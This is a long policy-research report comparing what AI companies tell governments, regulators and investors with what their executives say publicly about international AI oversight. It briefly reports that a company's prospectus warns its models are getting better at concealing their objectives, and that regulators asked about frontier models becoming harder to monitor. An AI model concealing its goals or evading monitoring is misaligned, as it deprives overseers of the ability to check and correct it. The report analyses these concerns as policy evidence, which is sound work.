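The German parliament's lobby register is a good place to search because it publishes position papers that companies send to EU and German bodies. Besides Meta's filing, it contains *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), a long submission that defends Google Search and discusses the certification of phones and web browsers. These subjects suggest that Google wrote it, but a coder should confirm this from the register entry before scoring it as Google's.

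The submission called for "not an overhaul, but targeted, strategic simplifications". It proposed raising the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, both to let the AI Office concentrate on the most advanced models and to match "international discussions". Anthropic had suggested the same figure to the US government in 2023. The submission also proposed that the EU explore a process based on capabilities to catch efficient models, which answers the objection Meta used to argue for deleting the threshold.

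They also asked that companies get at least six months between the final version of a separate code on labelling AI content and the date when the duties apply. They wanted the Commission to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems early or postpone the deadline. They also asked for permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias in any AI system, and for EU copyright duties to apply only to acts that EU copyright law governs.

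They accepted incident reporting but wanted a single EU portal, one template and a common deadline of 72 hours after a company confirms an incident. This would relax some cybersecurity laws that require a first warning within 24 hours, but it would be stricter than the five days the Code of Practice allows for a serious breach involving a frontier model.

#### OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI published its first economic blueprint for the EU, in which Lehane asked policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. The company supported the AI Act but complained of 100 digital laws and 270 regulators, heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* reported. A month earlier, it had warned the US government about state laws modelled on the EU's. These positions are compatible, since a company can accept a law in Europe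 without wanting US states to copy it, but OpenAI gave each audience the position that audience was more likely to welcome.

OpenAI answered the simplification consultation and then published its second blueprint in January 2026. In it, the company called the omnibus "essential to ensure coherence, proportionality, and workability in practice". It proposed a one-year effort to align definitions and thresholds across EU digital laws, and wanted new laws to "meet a high bar". Unlike Meta, it did not ask for Chapter V to be deleted.

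OpenAI also recommended in the blueprint, under the heading "International cooperation", that the EU promote "mutual recognition for AI safety and security testing" within the network of AI safety institutes. This is a level 2 recommendation (safety and market access) because OpenAI's stated reason was to reduce conflicting rules. OpenAI made a similar request in its American blueprint that June, so its 2026 advice to Brussels and Washington was consistent on this point.

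On 5 August 2026, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary added a new aim to the German lobbying register. The entry, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), states that the company supports setting up an AI safety institute in Germany and is contributing its experience from abroad. A national institute counts as level 0.

It is unclear what Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI asked for in the omnibus consultation, or whether all three replied.

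### What the EU changed

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Its main change to the AI Act was to delay the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as job applications, credit scoring and law enforcement. A separate change to privacy law would have let Google, Meta, OpenAI and others train models on Europeans' personal data, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025).

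Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission blamed slow preparation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. CCIA, a trade association that later asked the UN to avoid binding frameworks, welcomed the package. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a non-profit that monitors the financial industry, objected that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

The Parliament and the member states adopted the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). High-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus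 also banned more practices, widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

Meta got the delay to the high-risk rules but not the deletion of Chapter V. The Commission's powers to enforce that chapter began on schedule, nine days after the omnibus appeared. The probable Google filing was more successful, as its requests for more time on high-risk systems and more room to process data to counter bias were granted. But many European companies and several governments had also asked for a delay, and technical standards were late, so the result is poor evidence of any single company's influence.

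The delay also applied to the Act's rules on uses such as hiring software and credit scoring. These uses matter a great deal to the people they affect, but they are the part of the Act least related to executives' calls for international oversight. Altman and Amodei raised loss of control and catastrophic misuse with the Security Council. A headline saying that Europe had postponed its AI rules could easily mislead readers into thinking that frontier models had escaped regulation.

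Critics of the Act were also disappointed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU regulates high-risk AI too heavily, and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

The Commission gained its powers less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

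By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Altman told the Security Council in September that developers should report incidents quickly. The Commission's questions two months later also concern incident reporting, and a company that answers them wrongly can be fined. A full and prompt answer would be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to incident reporting than the speech. However, the answers are confidential, and a follow-up question does not show that the first reply was evasive.

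Outside evaluation is less developed. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. With 36 people, the Commission would struggle to verify such claims for every frontier model, so companies that accepted outside evaluation in 2025 have so far undergone little of it.

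### The EU's international digital strategy

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published an international digital strategy in June 2025, after a short call for evidence that spring. The call concerned how Europe should work with other countries on technology, so a company could have asked for almost any international arrangement within its scope. A company's silence would therefore have been more significant here than in the omnibus consultation. It is unclear whether any of the six companies replied, so their positions should be listed as "not found".

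Europe has since given companies more specific proposals to support or oppose. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway launched an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backed. Monitoring is level 1 if the body only gathers evidence and level 3 if it checks companies. The open letter to EU leaders supported a similar Canadian idea, a Technology Stability Board for AI.

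After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, said it was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the UN. If the Commission consults on any of these plans, OpenAI could repeat its request for mutual recognition of tests, or go further and ask for a body with powers like those its founders described in 2023.

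### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join. The EU, Britain and the United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

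Governments disagreed over whether the treaty should cover companies. An early draft that negotiators published in January 2023 applied to AI systems run by public or private bodies. The United States reportedly wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and let each country decide about the private sector, while the European Commission wanted broader coverage.

Under the final text, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a state only has to "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later. The treaty exempts national security, as well as most research and development before a system reaches the testing stage.

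The convention is level 4 in form because it binds the states that ratify it, but it may require very little of a frontier company. A state could choose other measures, and the convention creates no inspectorate, only a conference where the parties review how it is working. Two countries could both comply even if one regulated OpenAI strictly and the other only published guidance.

It is unclear what the six companies asked for. Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) had joined a formal partnership with the Council in 2017, and industry representatives could attend the negotiations as observers. But governments drafted the treaty in a group that excluded observers, both companies and campaigners. The public record therefore shows which states wanted to spare the private sector, but not whether any company had asked them to. An executive who wants binding international rules could still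 ask governments to choose the stricter option in their declarations, which would not require a new treaty.

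## Lobbying records, trade associations and securities filings

A company that pressed American officials to keep the private sector out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty would normally have had to report lobbying on the subject, but not which side it took. Campaign donations, trade associations' letters and share prospectuses have similar gaps. These sources are still useful because companies aim most of them at officials or investors and can be punished for false statements in some.

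### What a US lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must file a report with Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the subjects the company lobbied on (often with bill numbers), the houses of Congress and federal agencies it contacted, its lobbyists' names and an estimate of its spending. The company does not have to name the officials it met, divide the spending among subjects or state what it wanted. Two companies could both list "AI safety standards" when one was asking for a strict law and the other was trying to stop it.

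The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count public speeches, testimony to Congress or written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts, so it does not cover Altman's Senate testimony or OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan. Reports filed under the Act mostly cover private meetings, calls and messages, where a company could contradict both its chief executive's public statements and its own policy submissions without outsiders noticing.

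Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published lobbying spending by company for the first quarter of 2026. For later quarters, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives a figure for Anthropic, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives one for Meta.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Later figure |
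| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.9 million (third quarter) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1 million | Not found |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | Not found |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million (second quarter) |
| OpenAI | $1 million | Only a combined figure |
| X, Musk's social network | $190,000 | Not found |

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta's spending hardly grew over the same period, and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put it at $5.8 million. The newer companies started with lower spending but are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI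 in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had set company spending records by the spring.

These totals are a poor guide to how hard each company lobbies on AI. Meta also lobbies on content moderation, privacy, digital taxes and online safety, while Anthropic has little to lobby about except AI. Companies can also use either the Act's definition of lobbying or the tax code's, which includes some lobbying of state governments, so two companies' totals may not cover the same activities.

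### International governance in the lobbying reports

The subjects that journalists highlighted from the 2026 reports do not include international AI governance. Axios listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards as subjects for Anthropic, and reported meetings with members of both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. According to Gold's headline, AI labs also talked about antitrust, which matters for Amodei's plan to pace the frontier.

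Anthropic says on its policy page that only governments can "negotiate the international agreements and export controls" that govern AI across borders. Its reported lobbying subjects include export controls but not international agreements. This is weak evidence that it does not lobby on such agreements, because Axios named only some of the subjects and "AI safety standards" could include international ones. A coder should record international governance as "not found" until someone has read every company's full entries. Even a complete search would prove little, because the law allows companies to describe their lobbying in a few general words.

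A leak in October 2026 revealed details that a lobbying report omits. Anthropic had written its policy proposals as a draft federal bill and shared it with a small number of congressional offices, and someone gave a version to the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because certain ideas were so new and Anthropic was still working on "if or how they can be converted into policy language". He gave Amodei's September essay on pacing as an example.

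Five weeks after Amodei publicly asked for a slower pace of AI development, his lobbyists had no legislative text to bring it about. Cimino's explanation is plausible, because Congress has no earlier limit on the pace of AI development to copy. It will be less plausible if Anthropic's drafts still omit the idea next autumn.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, not its ideal law, but thinks Anthropic was still offering too weak a starting point in September. He adds that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

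### The EU Transparency Register

The European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission share a register of lobbyists. Organisations have to join it before they can meet a commissioner or get long-term passes to the Parliament. Each entry lists the organisation's aims, the EU laws it is trying to influence, the associations it belongs to, how many people it employs to lobby and a range for its yearly spending on lobbying. The Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists.

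A researcher can often learn who met whom in Brussels, which the American reports do not show. But the spending figures are annual ranges, so they cannot show a burst of lobbying before a vote, and they leave out lobbying of ministers in national capitals. An entry also need not state a position. Meta, which asked the Commission to delete Chapter V, and OpenAI, which praised the code based on it, could both list just "AI Act". The German register is more useful here because it includes position papers.

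A limited search found no current spending figures from the EU register for any of the six companies. Adding EU figures to the American totals would be a mistake anyway, because the two systems count different activities over different periods.

### When an association opposes what a member supports

A trade association usually adopts a position that its committees or its largest members will accept, then argues for it under its own name. A member that disagrees can object in public, resign or keep quiet. Keeping quiet is the easiest choice, and it lets the company benefit from the association's lobbying without defending it. But a company that was outvoted might also keep quiet, so silence does not show that a member agrees with the association's position.

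Some of the opposition to New York's RAISE Act, one of the state measures that OpenAI later wanted Congress to build on, came through industry associations. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta opposed the bill in 2025 through three affiliated groups: Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA. It also records opposition from an industry group "with ties to Google". "Ties" could mean a board seat or a small donation, so the Google entry is much weaker evidence than the Meta entry.

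CCIA also asked the UN in March 2026 to run the Global Dialogue without binding frameworks. Meta's connection with CCIA makes the letter relevant to Meta but does not make it Meta's position. Four months later, Meta's chief scientist signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement as an individual, so CCIA's letter alone does not show the range of opinion inside the company.

California's SB 53 offers a better basis for attribution. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, argued that the bill was too broad and that its reporting duties could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. Google had made the same complaint about trade secrets under its own name in Washington and Brussels. A coder can reasonably connect an association's argument to a member when the member's own documents contain it.

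Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the bill from OpenAI, but it quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align the state with "federal and global safety guidelines" instead of adding requirements. OpenAI was using international cooperation as an argument for fewer state rules. The guidelines were voluntary, so California would have given up enforceable duties by relying on them, though companies can sincerely favor this approach because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty.

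The most useful association documents on international oversight may be comments to the US Trade Representative, the office that negotiates American trade agreements and asks each year for examples of foreign trade barriers. An association that lists the EU's AI Act as a barrier is objecting to a specific regional rule and asking the US government to press for its removal. Before drawing conclusions about a company, a coder should check whether it belonged to the association that year and whether it had itself praised the rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code in 2025, so if an association complained about Chapter V of the Act while any of them was a member, it would clearly be opposing what a member had accepted.

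### Money in the 2026 elections

Technology companies, their investors and their executives also funded political groups in the November 2026 midterm elections. Many of these groups were super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Tech Oversight estimates that the industry contributed more than $190 million to super PACs. Because an industry total cannot show what any one company wants, the donors have to be considered separately.

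| Donor | Type of money | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action: $40 million |
| Meta | Company | Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project: "tens of millions of dollars" pledged |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Investor | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Individual | Leading the Future |

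Earle (2026) reports the Anthropic figure in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, and Issue One, a group that wants to reduce money's influence in politics, reports the Meta pledge.

Two of the groups took opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost the primary. Earle describes Leading the Future as "OpenAI-linked", a label that OpenAI had already disputed.

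On 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no employee-funded political committee. It said that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal, that the company did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It promised to be open about any change of approach.

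Researchers can check the statement's claims about super PACs against federal election records, because those committees have to name their donors. If the statement is correct, Leading the Future's advertisements should not count as OpenAI's position. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and in September he signed the White House accord for the company. Officials who deal with him may reasonably wonder which laws he would welcome, even if the money he donated did not come from OpenAI. The statement also dates from five months before the election, so it does not rule out later donations.

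Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, explained that money to Earle by saying that a company benefits when regulation hinders its competitors. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, which he considers far weaker. The Future of Life Institute notes, however, that Amodei eventually thought the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

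This evidence does not establish what the donors want internationally, because the disputes that Earle and Issue One describe are about Congress and the states. Donations are good evidence of which candidates a company is willing to help, but a candidate who favours federal testing of AI models may have no opinion about an international inspectorate.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in this filing, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the contents, and the cover carries a warning that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

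Liability makes the filing a good source on facts such as who controls the company, but the filing is less informative about risks. Lawyers include nearly every risk because leaving out a serious one can lead to a lawsuit, while a warning that something "could" happen is hard to prove false. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk factors take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages.

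In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. It also warns that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan thinks these may be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains instead that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both descriptions can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

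#### International rules

The filing's passages on other countries mostly describe how their rules could hurt the business. In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) summarises a warning that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and release products faster. Anthropic also expects that American and Chinese rules could diverge, with Washington restricting companies' dealings with China and Beijing limiting access to American models.

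That warning is consistent with wanting either weaker rules at home or an agreement that also binds less regulated rivals. Amodei's essays suggest the second, but risk factors don't request a policy, so none of these passages gets a strength level. The passages do show that Anthropic considers uneven regulation a commercial problem, which gives it a financial reason to want rules that cover many countries if it expects strict ones at home.

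#### Slowing development

According to Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will accept embedded evaluators but will limit the pace of frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. This matches Amodei's September plan, in which the evaluators were the only part the company committed to immediately. The condition that rivals also slow down therefore appears both in the plan and in what Anthropic tells investors.

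The business plan is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public warnings. Mowshowitz describes the core of the plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In June, Favaro and Clark had cited the same process as a reason the world might need a pause. Anthropic can race and call for a collective pause without contradicting itself, but investors are buying shares in a company that plans to win the race, and a pause would interrupt that plan.

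A pause in training would also be expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Anthropic will presumably pay this over many years, and it could use idle chips to serve customers during a pause. Still, the longer a pause lasted, the harder the commitments would be to justify. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch.

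Anthropic tells investors that it may delay a model's release, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use after assessing the risks. It decides this one product at a time. Under a separate company policy that Sharma describes, the chief executive and another officer decide whether the risk assessments are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses much of the risk anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve. The trust can elect most of the board, but outside shareholders can ask a court to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a large class of voting shares for a year. Few investors could afford that stake in a company this valuable.

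#### The cost of regulation, and of asking for it

In June 2026 the Commerce Department suddenly put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customers' access to them until the restrictions ended. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns that such restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It also discloses that its compliance with export rules has not always been effective, and that it has reported breaches to the authorities. Securities filings are most valuable for admissions like these, which a company has no reason to volunteer in a speech.

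Anthropic's IPO filing also treats the company's own advocacy as a risk, warning that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had grounds for the warning, since the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute makes it more plausible that Anthropic expects its safety positions to harm it, but because it was about military use, it doesn't show that officials punish companies for supporting international oversight.

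Anthropic's shares soared on 30 November, the day Amodei shared a new essay calling for significant federal regulation, according to *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026). The essay does not seem to have deterred investors, but one day's trading cannot show that shareholders liked it, since prices move for many reasons.

#### The other companies

OpenAI's lawyers were working on its share offering in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, but a limited search found no published prospectus. When one appears, researchers can compare its passages on slowing down and on the cost of common standards with Altman's Security Council speech. xAI has no shares of its own to sell, and a prospectus from its owner, SpaceX, would have to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet,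 went public years ago, but they describe their main risks in annual reports, which carry legal liability as prospectuses do. Those reports go back to before 2023, so a researcher could check whether the companies began warning investors about AI regulation when their executives began asking for it.

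## How to tell why a statement and a filing differ

Submissions, lobbying reports and prospectuses can show that a company asked a government for less than its chief executive asked for in public, but they rarely show why. There are at least six possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same company. A gap alone is consistent with most of them, so a coder needs to look for evidence against each one.

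| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic talk | Support fades as enforceable duties become more likely | Support as strong for a bill as on a stage |
| Scope | Filings omit oversight only when the consultation did not ask about it | Silence in reply to a request that invited the subject |
| Audience | Companies ask less of governments that have rejected oversight | Asking a hostile government anyway, or asking a friendly one for no more |
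| Division of labour | Executives and policy staff write about different things but do not conflict | The same person asking for different things in the two records |
| Changed beliefs | Both records move after an event, in the direction it suggests | Requests that weaken while evidence of danger grows |
| Conditional support | A company races, but asks for rules that would bind everyone | Never asking a government for those rules |

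### Strategic talk

Economists call statements that are free to make and impossible to check "cheap talk", but such statements can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who advises a receiver before the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. When the two want different things, the sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more precise the report can be.

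Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its next model is and a regulator does not (an example adapted from Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). The danger is 0, 4, 8 or 12, all equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger, while the company wants it 3 points lower. If the regulator believed whatever the company reported, a company whose model had a danger of 12 would report 8, because it wants a strictness of 9 and 8 is closer to that than 12 is. The regulator can work this out, so it would not believe precise reports.

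A cruder report can be honest. Suppose the company can say only "extreme" or "not extreme", and the regulator sets a strictness of 12 for "extreme" and 4 (the average of 0, 4 and 8) for "not extreme". A company with a danger of 12 wants a strictness of 9, which is closer to 12 than to 4, so it admits that the danger is extreme. At the lower levels it prefers 4, so it truthfully reports "not extreme". If the company wanted rules only 1 point looser than the danger level, it could report all four levels honestly. If it wanted them 5 points looser, it would say "not extreme" even at a danger of 12, and the regulator would learn nothing.

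An executive's warning can be informative even though making it requires no sacrifice, especially if it invites stricter rules than the company wants. But judging this requires knowing whether the company wants stricter or looser rules. If Anthropic wanted strict rules because they would hurt its competitors, as some critics suspect, there would be more reason to doubt its warnings than its reassurances.

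Written replies to the White House in 2025 carried little more legal risk than speeches, so legal consequences cannot explain why a company would ask for more in one than in the other. A fair test of whether companies speak strategically needs a setting in which their words have consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold facts but not lie, at the other. A prospectus falls somewhere between them. Backing a bill carries a different risk, which is that the bill might pass.

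The best pair for this test is Amodei's September 2026 essay and the draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. The draft left out his proposed limits on the speed of AI progress, as we would expect if the essay were strategic talk. But we would then also expect Anthropic to avoid proposing strong powers over its own products. In June, Amodei wrote that the company's legislative proposal on model testing included mandatory outside testing and a government power to block deployment. The omission in October is therefore only weak evidence of strategic talk.

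### Evidence from other commitments

Researchers have studied similar gaps in climate policy for much longer. InfluenceMap's *58% of Top Companies’ Climate Commitments Clash with Their Own Corporate Lobbying* (2023) takes its title from its main finding, based on an assessment of 293 large companies. HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying* summarises a 2024 study by Leippold, Sautner and Yu of 4,055 American listed firms over two decades. On average, the firms spent $277,155 a year on lobbying against climate policy and $184,564 on lobbying for it. Some also kept obvious climate words out of their lobbying reports, a practice known as "camouflaged lobbying". A keyword search of AI companies' reports could miss activity for the same reason.

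The spending figures are uncertain because Leippold and colleagues had to infer each firm's position from party politics. They counted reports aligned with Republicans as anti-climate and those aligned with Democrats as pro-climate, so a firm that used Republican contacts to argue for wind subsidies would be counted as anti-climate. Camouflage was also common among firms that had switched from opposing climate policy to supporting it, so a firm that hides its lobbying is not necessarily working against its public promises.

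A mismatch can also be unintentional. HEC Paris, a business school, lists poor oversight, departments that don't talk to each other and trade associations as possible causes, though it argues that the mismatch damages public trust whatever the cause. InfluenceMap's 58% therefore measures conflict between commitments and lobbying, and the rate of insincerity could be much lower.

The closest research on AI examines whether companies keep their promises. Six of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments responded to a 2024 investigation by Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review, which found that the companies had introduced some technical safeguards but had made less visible progress on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues compare these findings with their own study of the commitments and largely agree. The companies seem to have done more of what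 they could do alone than of what would let outsiders check on them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes voluntary promises will lead to international oversight.

Some evidence also favours formal submissions. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American regulations and extracted the citations and references commenters offered as evidence. They conclude that their findings complicate the view that comments alone let industry capture regulators through its control of information. Evidence is more credible when a regulator can check it. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude was getting better at tasks related to biological weapons, for example, government testers could run their own tests.

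### What the consultation asked

Scope is the easiest explanation to check because the notices requesting comment are public. It explains fairly well why OpenAI's 2023 reply to NTIA left out the international agency its founders had proposed, since NTIA had asked mainly about American policy. However, the reply did include a milder international request.

The scope of the government's request can't explain why a 2025 filing omits international safety standards, because the notice invited comments on international collaboration. However, the notice requested "priority actions that should be included in the plan", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), and the White House later described it as seeking "AI policy priorities" from interested parties. A company that left out international safety standards therefore evidently ranked them below its other requests, but it might still have welcomed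 them.

### What the government wanted to hear

Audience better explains OpenAI's 2025 filing. Around the time of the submission, Lehane described the administration as "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations about AI strategy, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. He said the filing set out the company's goal of ensuring that the United States prevailed in building democratic AI. On its website, OpenAI told the public that people's freedom to use AI needed protection from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

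The interview, the web page and the filing match closely. A coder will find a wide gap between the filing and Altman's speeches of 2026, but almost none between the filing and OpenAI's public statements from the same weeks. OpenAI had adapted both its public statements and its filing to the new government, at least for American audiences. That may be opportunistic, but it is different from telling the public one thing and officials another.

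The same influence may also affect statements that no company filed. Fortune (2026) suggested that the employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" might have chosen vague wording because officials had recently restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Two observations suggest that Washington's hostility was not the only thing that held OpenAI back. Google asked the same White House office for international cooperation on safety. And OpenAI's 2026 requests in Brussels were about as modest as those in Washington, when it should have asked for much more in Brussels if hostility in Washington were the only reason.

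### Who wrote the document

An executive and a policy team may want the same thing and still write very different documents because the documents have different purposes. OpenAI's texts of June 2026 fit this explanation well. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the announcement of its plan for Congress, describes how the United States could build lasting institutions. Days later, Altman and Pachocki told the general public that the world should ultimately have an international organisation. If the texts differed only in purpose, the policy staff should have taken up the executives' ideas when those ideas became relevant. Lehane did so in July, when he repeated Altman's proposal for a forum to American lawmakers, and in September, when he cited Pachocki's warning as a reason to legislate.

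Division of labour cannot explain a difference between two texts by the same person. Lehane signed the March 2025 filing, in which he asked for a "voluntary partnership" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). He also signed the September 2026 essay, in which he demanded mandatory national rules, argued that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress", and promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support". His job was much the same in both years, so something else must have changed.

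### What the company had learned

Lehane said the technology had changed. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the day Pachocki called for an industry slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). But a company can use alarming news to justify a change it wanted anyway, so a better test is whether the new position responds to what the company learned.

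OpenAI's position on incident reporting passes this test. The company's September proposal for international standards covered failures in testing, a gap in its June blueprint that the Hugging Face attack had exposed. Two days later, Altman asked the Security Council for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, according to ABC News, so his statements and the company's formal proposals had moved in the same direction. None of the other five explanations fits this pair as well.

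Amodei's change of mind was larger. In January 2026 he wrote that substantially slowing the technology was untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going, but eight months later he called for a slower pace. In his June essay he defended Anthropic's earlier, more modest requests, arguing that a law written before the dangers were clear might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He cited the company's own safety policy as a warning that, with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the effort.

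Anthropic's filings fit that account poorly. The company asked for milder domestic rules in 2025 than in 2023, even though its own tests showed that Claude had become more capable of dangerous work. If growing danger had determined the requests, they would have become stronger. Anthropic may have learned from its safety policy to distrust early rules, or it may have adjusted to a new administration.

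### Racing while asking for restraint

Amodei and Hassabis say they cannot slow down alone, and Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, with developer A's payoff first in each cell.

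| | B restrains itself | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in both cases, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

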